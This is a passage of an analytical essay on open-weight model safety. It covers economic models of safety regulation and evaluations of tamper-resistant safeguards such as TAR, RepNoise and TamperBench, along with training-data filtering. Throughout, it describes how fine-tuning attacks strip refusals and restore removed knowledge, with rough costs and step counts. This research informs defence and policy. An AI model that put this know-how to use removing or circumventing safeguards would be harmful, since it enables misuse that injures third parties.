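| 1.6 on D | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 on D | 0.26 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
| 1.1 on G | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.495 | 1.6 |
| 1 on G, 1.6 on D | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 on G, 2.2 on D | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.595 | 1.595 |
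| 2 on G, 4 on D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A minimum on G keeps D's minimum from backfiring, because G can no longer save money by contributing nothing. If D's minimum is 1.6, a minimum of 0.45 on G is enough, which is less than half of what G would contribute voluntarily. Contributing only 0.45 and relying on D for the rest earns G slightly less than the 1.5 it earns by contributing 1, so it goes back to contributing 1.

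Minimums of 1.1 and 2.2 do better still, since safety rises and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. The firms need a law to reach these levels because a voluntary agreement wouldn't hold. Once G had brought safety to 1.1, D could stop at 2.1 and earn 1.6 instead of 1.595. G would then earn only 1.495, less than if it had never made the agreement. G can foresee this, so without a law holding D to 2.2, it doesn't keep its side either. Laufer and colleagues compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain from cooperating but neither can trust the other to do so.

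Each firm underinvests because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the resulting revenue. Tsoy's chatbot provider underinvested for much the same reason. In the example, the firms' combined profit is highest with minimums of 2 and 4, double the levels they choose on their own. Even those minimums don't account for strangers' losses, which appear in neither firm's profit.

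Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some AI companies call for regulation. The same table also offers a less flattering explanation. G gains 0.1 from the rule that lowers safety to 1.6, while D loses 1.18. An original developer that wants the law to regulate uses of AI rather than models may sincerely believe in that approach, but it would also have a financial reason to support it.

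### Adding performance

Firms also spend money on making a model more capable, which can raise or lower the cost of safety work. In a fuller version of the game, each firm chooses a level of performance as well as a level of safety, and buyers pay for both. Laufer and colleagues solved this version by computer for 105,651 pairs of legal minimums, assuming that the firms split revenue evenly and that safety costs did not depend on performance.

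Without regulation, final safety was 0.5. Rules backfired when they set D's minimum safety level just below 0.5 and required little or nothing of G. Rules that spread the burden more evenly could leave both firms better off.

A second set of 49,686 simulated games varied the revenue split to test whether the firms could avoid the problem by bargaining once they knew the rule. The researchers tried splits that maximized the firms' combined profit, the product of their profits, or the smaller of the two profits. Some rules backfired under all three kinds of split. Combined profit was highest with a minimum of 0.5 on G and 1 on D, again double the unregulated levels.

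In another case, three adapters use the same developer's general-purpose model, for instance in healthcare, law and finance. A single safety minimum for the adapters lowered safety in all three fields, while a minimum for the developer alone raised it slightly in each.

In further simulations, Laufer and colleagues varied how much safety work added to the cost of performance work. When the law regulated only D, G worked only on performance and left safety to D. This would be worrying for open weights, because anyone who downloaded G's model without going through D would get its performance without D's safety work.

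The simulations show how widely the result holds within the model, but they use no data from real companies and do not show how large the effect would be in practice. Most of them also include only one adapter, while a popular open-weight model has many, often competing with each other. Laufer and colleagues leave open how such competition would change the results.

### Why stripping does not fit the model

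The game is a reasonable description of a software company that adapts a model under a contract with its developer, but not of someone who strips safeguards from a model, because it assumes that buyers pay for safety and that D cannot reduce the safety G has built in.

People who want a stripped model want it because the safeguards are gone. Extra safety makes the product less valuable to them, so a modifier serving them has no reason to add any. The original developer, G, usually receives no share of what such a modifier earns. If that share, d, is zero, the formula for G's contribution also gives zero. Real developers of open weights do spend something on safeguards, but for reasons outside the game, partly to protect their reputation and partly because many of them sell hosted versions of the same models.

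Laufer and colleagues compare G's safety level to a base camp from which D can only climb. Stripping safeguards lowers safety below that level. They leave to later work a problem they acknowledge in a footnote, that fine-tuning for better performance can erode safety, particularly when the weights are open. Even a well-intentioned modifier may therefore end up below b₀.

The game also assumes that D either obeys the law or leaves the market. In the standard case, B is hard to find and owns little, so B can ignore the law.

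This changes what backfiring would mean for open weights. Suppose G publishes its weights but still earns a share of revenue from commercial adapters through its licence. With a legal minimum of 1.6 on D alone, G cuts its own contribution from 1 to 0. The minimum limits the damage only for people who use a law-abiding company's product. D's customers still get a safety level of 1.6, but anyone who downloads G's original weights gets 0 instead of 1.

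A rule cannot backfire in this way if firms would invest nothing in safety without it, because there is no voluntary spending to displace. Developers probably spend much less on protecting strangers than on preventing errors that annoy their customers. So for the harms most relevant to stripped models, low spending is likely a bigger problem than the risk that a badly designed law will reduce it.

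### When stripping pays

A simple extension that is not part of Laufer and colleagues' model can illustrate the modifier's decision. Let V be how much more a stripped copy is worth to the modifier than an intact one, and let R be the cost of removing the safeguards. The modifier strips the model when V exceeds R. In the standard case, V is $5,000 and R is $200, so B strips the model.

In the original game, each unit of safety that G adds makes the final product one unit safer. Here, more refusal training does not make the stripped copy safer if B can still remove all of it for $200. For a given V, G's spending protects strangers from B only if it raises R above V. Raising R from $200 to $4,900 would not stop B, but raising it to $5,100 would.

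Stopping B would bring a net benefit of $45,200, which is the expected loss to strangers minus B's gain. G pays for the tamper resistance but receives none of this benefit.

Modifiers differ in how much they value a stripped copy. Suppose 900 value it at $500, 90 at $5,000 and 10 at $50,000.

| Removal cost R | People who strip the model themselves | People who can get a copy if one of them shares it |
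|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 |

Raising R to $10,000 would deter 99% of these people from stripping the model themselves. But since one shared copy can serve everyone, tamper resistance would have to deter the most motivated person who is willing to share.

This may be too pessimistic. The most motivated modifiers may not release their copies. A criminal group, for example, might sell access to its copy instead. A host that removes stripped copies makes them harder to find, so a high R and active moderation are worth more together than separately. Even a delay of a few months before the first stripped copy appears could give defenders time to prepare.

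The law can discourage stripping by adding an expected penalty to R. Duties on modifiers, such as those in European Union law, work partly this way. But an expected penalty of $100 raises B's total cost of stripping only from $200 to $300, still far below $5,000.

A developer can also change V by making its model refuse fewer harmless requests, which gives people less reason to remove its safeguards. This might be cheaper than making the safeguards harder to remove, and customers would welcome it, but it would have no effect on someone who wants the model for a crime.

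### Models of openness

So far we have assumed that G publishes its weights. Economists have also studied how developers decide whether to publish, which matters here because a developer that expects to pay more for safety might choose not to.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines laws that exempt "open-source" models from certain rules. It scores openness from 0, for an unreleased model, to 1, for a model with every component public and no restrictions on use. A developer whose model scores below the law's threshold pays a penalty, which represents the cost of complying with the rules.

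In this game, greater openness makes an AI model cheaper to adapt and saves its developer some hosting costs. It also reduces what the developer can charge, so the developer relies more on reputational benefits. The developer meets the open-source threshold only if the penalty for falling short would cost more than the added openness. The penalty therefore has to be larger to have any effect when the definition of open source is stricter. It also has to be larger for a more capable model, because the developer has more revenue to lose.

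For weak models, Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen threshold and penalty can benefit both the developer and the adapter. For strong models, regulation can at most shift some of the gains from the developer to the adapter. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both firms worse off and the model no more open. If both are very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

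The game does not account for harm to third parties, even if the developer manages safety risks badly. Releasing a more open model costs the developer more, and Qiu and colleagues mention safety risk management as one of those costs. They treat openness and performance as generally beneficial, but say that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks.

Competition can also affect how open a developer wants to be. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets a licence fee and a level of openness, knowing that a rival will arrive later. A company that builds products on the developer's model learns how to work with it, which gives the company a reason to stay. But the tools and information the developer publishes can also help the company switch to the rival.

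When there is little to learn, the developer makes its model fully open, charges a high fee, and accepts losing the customer. When learning matters more, it makes the model less open so that switching is harder. When learning matters a great deal, it cuts its fee and makes the model somewhat more open, because the customer's experience with the model is enough reason to stay.

A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. A developer that can no longer keep its customer has no reason to offer a low fee, so it raises the fee while it still can. The customer then invests less in adapting the model, and the resulting loss can exceed everyone's later gains from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is just as useful with the rival's model.

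Real developers seem to treat openness as a business decision. Xu and colleagues point out that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but did not release downloadable weights for Muse Spark in 2026. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges businesses for hosting them. By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. A developer in Alibaba's position earns money when businesses use its models, so it has some reason to provide the safety those businesses want, but much less reason to make the safeguards hard to remove.

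Xu and colleagues' model includes two developers, a company that adapts their models, and the people who use its product. It leaves out strangers harmed by copies stripped of their safeguards. Including them could change the policy advice from both game-theoretic models. If the harm grows with a model's abilities and with how freely people can alter it, pushing the developer of a strong model to publish its weights might harm strangers more than it benefits adapters. In that case, a developer that keeps its weights private only to retain customers would also protect strangers, though unintentionally.

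## Training safeguards to resist removal

Tamper resistance stops a modifier only if removing a safeguard costs more than the stripped copy is worth. Ordinary refusal training falls far short because a few steps of fine-tuning undo it. In each step, the training software processes a batch of examples, often 32 or 64, and then makes one small update to the weights. Several research groups have tried to train models so that removing the safeguards takes many more steps or leaves the model too damaged to use.

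*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), one of the most closely examined methods. The developer repeatedly modifies a copy of the model as a downstream developer might, checks how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original model so that more of the safeguard would survive next time.

### How TAR works

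The developer starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, this safeguard scrambles how the model internally represents text on a dangerous subject, so that it does little better than guessing when it answers questions about that subject. On its own, the scrambling is easy to undo. The developer then runs a loop:

1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as a modifier would.
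2. Measure how well the safeguard has survived in the copy at several points along the way.
3. Estimate which change to the original weights would have helped it survive better.
4. Estimate separately which change would keep the model good at harmless tasks.
5. Make one small update to the original weights that combines the two, discard the copy and start again.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran this loop 750 times for each dangerous subject. In slightly simplified notation, the developer is looking for weights θ that minimize

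λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · U(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated modifier has fine-tuned them. T is a penalty that is high when the safeguard has failed, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. U is a penalty for lost ability that combines the model's error in predicting harmless text with a measure of how far its internal processing of that text has drifted since the loop began. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much resistance counts relative to ability.

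The first term is hard to minimize because the developer measures T on the attacked copy but has to change the original. An exact calculation would trace the effect of every original weight through the whole simulated attack, which would take too much computation with billions of weights. TAR approximates this by working out which change would improve the attacked copy and applying that change to the original.

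The results depended heavily on the choice of T. Tamirisa and colleagues did better by rewarding the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next word throughout the attack than by maximizing the modifier's training error. When they maximized the error, it shot up during the first few simulated steps and then fell again, so a modifier would only have had to keep training. For safeguards based on refusals, they used a different T, which checks whether the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

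### What the first tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They tested it on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They then attacked each protected model in 24 to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. These are the figures from the revised version of the paper, in per cent:

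| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR was a large improvement on the best earlier defence tested. With that defence, the biosecurity score was about 30 before the attacks and averaged 61 afterwards.

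TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against an ordinary refusal-trained model. The TAR model was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 on a standard test, compared with 8.1 for the original.

Some researchers had thought the problem intractable, so even partial success was encouraging. The first version of the paper claimed much more, including resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

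### How the tests overstated durability

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful text into random noise. The researchers mostly tested each defence against the kinds of fine-tuning its inventors had said it could withstand.

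Much of the difference came from chance. Fine-tuning software usually shuffles its training examples, and a different order gives a slightly different model. Qi and colleagues ran three 1,000-step attacks from the TAR paper five times each, with different random orders. The paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, the best attempt with each attack scored above 60 per cent, not far below the undefended model. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported them. But a modifier whose first attempt fails can try again and keep the best result.

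Averages caused a similar problem. The first TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach using one dataset. The mean gives some indication of how a typical attack would turn out, but a modifier needs only one successful attack to strip the model.

Scores also depended on the format of the questions. The first public TAR model scored close to chance on the biosecurity questions in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could restore much of what TAR and RepNoise had supposedly removed. Apparently, the knowledge was still in the weights and the defences had only made it harder to reach.

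Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and revised their paper. They found that the training data they had treated as harmless contained a good deal of dangerous material, and that a software bug had caused their tests to reuse orderings from training. After they fixed both problems, the weakness to chat formatting disappeared. The safeguard held fairly consistently for 500 steps, a tenth of the number originally claimed, but was unpredictable at 1,000.

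A single run can still lead a developer to pick the less reliable defence. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence called BECON, using a score on which lower is safer. In the first run of one test, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON scored 27.5. In the next two runs, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored about 24.6 both times.

### TamperBench

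Researchers who designed defences had also been choosing their own attacks and measures of success, which made the defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a common test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which already had added defences. Two of the nine imitate well-meant fine-tuning that weakens a safeguard by accident, and the other seven are malicious.

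For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions that tests general ability, because a model that agreed to everything but could no longer reason would otherwise have looked dangerous.

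Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Harmfulness after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL, a newer defence | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.76 |

TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 but greatly reduced the model's general ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. CRL preserved general ability and reduced average harmfulness after well-meant fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

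One kind of attack did the most harm to 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so someone modifying a model would have done nearly as much damage without knowing the best method.

The differences between model families are harder to interpret. Qwen3 models that the company had further trained to act as assistants tended to resist tampering slightly better than the raw text predictors they were built from. Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, apparently because its assistant versions gave better answers to harmful requests once they stopped refusing. The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tried were no more resistant than smaller ones. Under one attack, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

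Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences into three models, in case the published versions were poor examples. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, and malicious attacks still brought average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

TamperBench has important gaps. Most of its models are small by current standards, and it mainly tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about defences that leave a model without the dangerous knowledge.

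### Why the defences wear away

The developer has to commit to a defence before release, whereas a modifier can study the weights first and then decide how long to train. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and argues that this order weakens them all. Some try to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, while others let it work but try to make the model lose its general ability in the process. All of them rely on limited assumptions about what the modifier will do, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights, and nothing maintains the protection once training goes beyond those assumptions.

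To test this, they built six of the defences into four models and kept the same harmful fine-tuning going for up to 3,375 steps, at three speeds. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. With Llama-3.1 at the fastest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

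One notable exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on a model named Zephyr, although the protected Zephyr started with much lower general ability than the original (0.43 against 0.66). In some other runs, harmfulness rose but ability fell, which would leave a modifier with a less useful product. Each run used a single random order and the same set of harmful examples, so the individual numbers are uncertain, but all 72 runs pointed the same way, which is hard to attribute to luck. TAR was not among the six defences tested.

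Defences can also fail against kinds of tampering that nobody simulated. During development, Tamirisa and colleagues found that one kind of attack raised their model's biosecurity score to 58.7 per cent. After they added a short version of it to the training loop, the same attack reached only 29.7 per cent. A developer can therefore repair a known weakness before release, but copies already downloaded will keep any weakness discovered later.

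*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the earlier approach of simulating attacks during training. A second benchmark, *TamperTest*, tracks a model's behaviour throughout an attack instead of checking only before and after, which should make a gradual loss of safeguards easier to see. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out fundamental limits on one class of defences and suggests that cryptography or changes to a model's architecture may be more promising.

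### Who pays for the attempt

The original developer pays for the extra computing. By the figures above, TAR takes 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps, or 48,000 steps, to protect one model against attacks of 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues reduced the computation by reusing points along a single simulated attack instead of running many separate ones, and they used eight data-centre GPUs, which any company that can train a model from scratch can afford. They warn, however, that larger models would be a computational challenge. Longer simulated attacks give better protection but add further to the cost.

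The larger drawback is probably lost ability, which affects everyone who uses the model. Tamirisa and colleagues tried two settings of λ₁ for biosecurity. The stronger one reduced the average score after attack from 39.9 to 35.2 per cent, but it also reduced general knowledge from 62.5 to 54.7. The developer's customers would notice the lost knowledge but not the added resistance, because resistance mostly benefits other people. A developer that considers only its own revenue would choose the weaker setting or leave TAR out.

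Safeguards that resist removal also burden developers who modify models for legitimate purposes, which is easy to overlook because few tests include these developers. Early results for them were fairly good. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity-protected model on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score on dangerous biology stayed near chance.

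When TAR blocks an attack, it does so partly by ruining the model's general performance. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as acceptable because it is up to the attacker to preserve the model's ability. But they acknowledge that an honest modifier whose data happens to include some of the restricted material could end up with a poor model for the same reason. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory might be more likely to have such data. Modifiers would then have to screen their data for topics they may not recognize without the developer's list. Other defences designed to make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning seem likely to create the same difficulty.

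Qi and colleagues also found that the revised TAR model had become too sensitive to harmless biology questions. A biologist who finds the protected model useless has a legitimate reason to look for a stripped one, so an oversensitive defence can increase demand for stripped models.

The law might give developers a reason to accept these drawbacks. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that releasing a model that criminals can easily customize might count as a failure to take reasonable care. But the argument depends on having a precaution that works. A court may be reluctant to call a developer careless for leaving out a defence that damages the product and that a persistent modifier can still get past.

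### Casual and determined modifiers

A defence that resists only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can still help, depending on who is doing the fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to data that was only 2 per cent harmful. They also adjusted two of the defences to suit it. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, a version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept harmfulness below 0.82.

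The weak attack reasonably represents someone who follows a basic recipe once and gives up, or a company whose customer-service data contains a little abusive language. Accidental damage is common enough to be worth preventing, and a company that breaks a safeguard by mistake isn't trying to get around the defence. Qi and colleagues suggest that even this more modest protection would be useful progress.

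Removing these safeguards costs very little. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion weights cost roughly $200. The most durable defence its author knew of, which relies on filtering the training data, withstood that many steps. At two cents a step, the 500 steps that TAR reliably withstands would cost about $10. In the standard case, B values an unrestricted copy at $5,000, so a defence of this type would have to withstand about 250,000 steps to deter B.

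This arithmetic is rough. Steps cost more on larger models, as Anthropic's $4,400 bill for stripping GLM-5.3 suggests, and the essay's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. A modifier also needs skill and suitable data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding the data is much of an obstacle. Skill is becoming less of an obstacle, according to the essay, because a modifier can have AI systems do the engineering.

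Removing a safeguard also gets cheaper over time. The essay estimates that the cost of computing for a given result falls by a factor of 1.4 a year from better hardware alone, and by 4.2 a year if better algorithms are included. To keep the cost of removal above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to remove today at the slower rate and about $700,000 at the faster one. No safeguard can make a modifier spend more than the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, since the modifier could do that instead. The essay concludes that tamper resistance is best seen as a way to gain time for other protective measures.

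The delay created by a removal-resistant safeguard ends as soon as one successful modifier shares a stripped copy, because everyone else can download it without doing any fine-tuning. A defence that lasts a few hundred fine-tuning steps therefore offers very little protection against harms that require a capable and well-funded criminal. It helps more where the likely culprits are careless or lazy and hosts remove stripped copies quickly.

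### What a developer could truthfully promise

Locksmiths address a similar problem with ratings. Qi and colleagues describe one called TL-15, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open, but it lets a buyer decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

A developer could make a similar statement about a model. It could list the kinds of fine-tuning it tested, the number of steps, how many times it repeated each test, and both the worst and average results. It could also report how much the defence reduced the model's general ability, and what happened when honest users fine-tuned the model on ordinary data. Ideally, it would let outsiders repeat the work. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning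 examples, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques for making models "unlearn" dangerous material. They consider the technical methods for reducing risk from open-weight models immature overall. For AI systems in general, they recommend several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. With an open-weight model, most of those layers are optional, so any promise of safety has to rest almost entirely on what is in the weights.

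Current evidence supports a developer's claim that its safeguards make accidental removal less likely and slow certain kinds of deliberate removal by a stated amount, but not a claim that they will keep a dangerous ability from someone determined to have it. If the developer makes the second claim anyway, businesses and regulators may trust it and relax other precautions, and strangers will also suffer the consequences of that mistake.

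## Leaving dangerous material out of training

TAR and similar defences are meant to keep people who modify a model from accessing dangerous knowledge it already has. Filtering the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge, has withstood fine-tuning much better.

### Why missing knowledge is hard to restore

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and mostly changes how the model uses that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who described fine-tuning as putting a "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. A little more fine-tuning on a related task can bring those abilities back. This probably explains why Qi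 and colleagues could restore supposedly deleted knowledge by fine-tuning on harmless data.

If a model has never read about a subject, removing its safeguards won't uncover any knowledge of it. General fluency doesn't help much, because nobody can work out the results of a particular virology experiment from a good command of English. A developer who wants the model to have that knowledge has to collect suitable documents and train the model on them for long enough that it learns what they contain.

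### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dangerous biology. The UK AI Security Institute's claim of a more than tenfold improvement over other defences comes from this work.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a list of technical terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on potentially dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks, as about 92 per cent did. The second stage is a classifier, a small model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology and everything else. Because it reads only the documents that the word list has flagged, it used about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the language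 model did. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs.

Each language model had 6.9 billion weights and read 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last 50 billion came from a separate mix with more instructional and specialized text. O'Brien and colleagues compared three versions:

- The unfiltered model read everything.
- The strictly filtered model read nothing that the word list had flagged, which excluded about 8 per cent of the main collection and 9 per cent of the final mix.
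- The less strictly filtered model read the same main collection as the strict one, but the classifier gave flagged documents in the final mix a second look. It cleared nearly half of them, so the model missed only 5 per cent of that mix.

The researchers also gave the unfiltered model a defence called circuit breaking, which uses fine-tuning to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text but not of harmless text. A second variant added simulated attacks on the model's internal activity. They left out TAR because it is expensive and unreliable.

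The standard test of dangerous biology can overstate what a model knows. It is multiple-choice with four options, and always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

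On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering. The two approaches differed much more once somebody tried to undo them or supplied the missing information:

| What the tester did | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on dangerous biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
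| Fine-tuned it on harmless encyclopedia text | No change | Quickly lost its protection |
| Included a passage containing the answer | Answered correctly | Mostly failed to answer |
| Fine-tuned it and included the passage | Answered correctly | Answered correctly |

The second row matters to developers who modify models in good faith. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents doesn't have to worry about accidentally restoring the dangerous knowledge, or check its data against a list of forbidden topics.

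O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on exam questions from 53 subjects outside biology, as well as on common sense and reading comprehension, and found no overall loss of ability. TAR, by comparison, lowered its model's general knowledge score by between 7 and 13 points. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests may miss some of the damage from discarding one document in twelve. A biologist would notice the missing material sooner than most users.

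### What filtering costs each side

The computing needed for filtering is a minor expense for the developer. At 0.83 per cent of the training cost, it would come to $830,000 for a $100 million training run. The share should be lower for larger models, because a model ten times the size costs about ten times as much to train on the same text, but filtering that text costs the same.

Filtering mistakes may be more expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover that a filter hasn't worked only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Text in many languages is hard to filter accurately, and it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

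The modifier also spends little on computing, since the 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, because someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be the real obstacle for an attacker. Their attack used a ready-made research collection, which cost more than $200,000 to create along with its test questions. That figure somewhat overstates the cost of an attack, because an attacker doesn't need to write test questions. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, but say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset affects the damage it can do. In the standard case, spending that much would deter B, who values an unrestricted copy at $5,000. It might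 not deter a well-funded group, and once one group had assembled the data, others could reuse it.

### Information supplied at the time of use

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but it doesn't stop the model from using a document supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions they wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Many current AI systems can search the web, so a user may not have to find the document.

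This matters less if the document contains everything the user needs, because anyone with the search tool can read it without the model. It matters more if the user has the right papers but can't understand them.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences work better together than either alone. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

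O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be even harder to correct than ignorance. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that were small by current standards, could not process images and had not been trained as chatbots. They stopped training the models soon after the unfiltered one passed 50 per cent on the biology test, so none could compete with other open models of the same size. A much more capable model might fill gaps in its knowledge by reasoning from the material it was trained on. An attack that nobody has tried yet might also work better than the ones in the paper.

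### Where filtering has failed

Filtering hasn't always worked. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish because model developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to find it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the filter was poor or whether a good filter doesn't work on a larger model. Casper and colleagues infer that the results may depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering.

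The breadth of the filter may matter too. On one reading of the research, removing an entire scientific or engineering field from the training data gives durable protection, while removing a niche topic does not. One plausible explanation is that a model learns most of what it needs for the niche topic from related material, so someone modifying the model has little left to add. If so, a developer who wants durable protection has to discard a lot of useful science.

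Filtering also works badly against general behaviour such as toxicity. Two groups, led by Maini and by Li, removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and then gave their models ordinary safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. Both groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognize and avoid it.

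O'Brien and colleagues accept this explanation for behaviour but not for facts. A model can produce an insult, or agree to a harmful request, without specialized knowledge, and it can learn the necessary language almost anywhere. A technical fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a developer has a realistic chance of removing all of them. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

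Hacking falls between the two. Writing an exploit takes specialized knowledge of how software fails, but also general programming skill, which no developer of a coding model is willing to give up. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. In October 2026, a Chinese company supplied some evidence from a model near the frontier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's account, in which the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training text and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed the security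 data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

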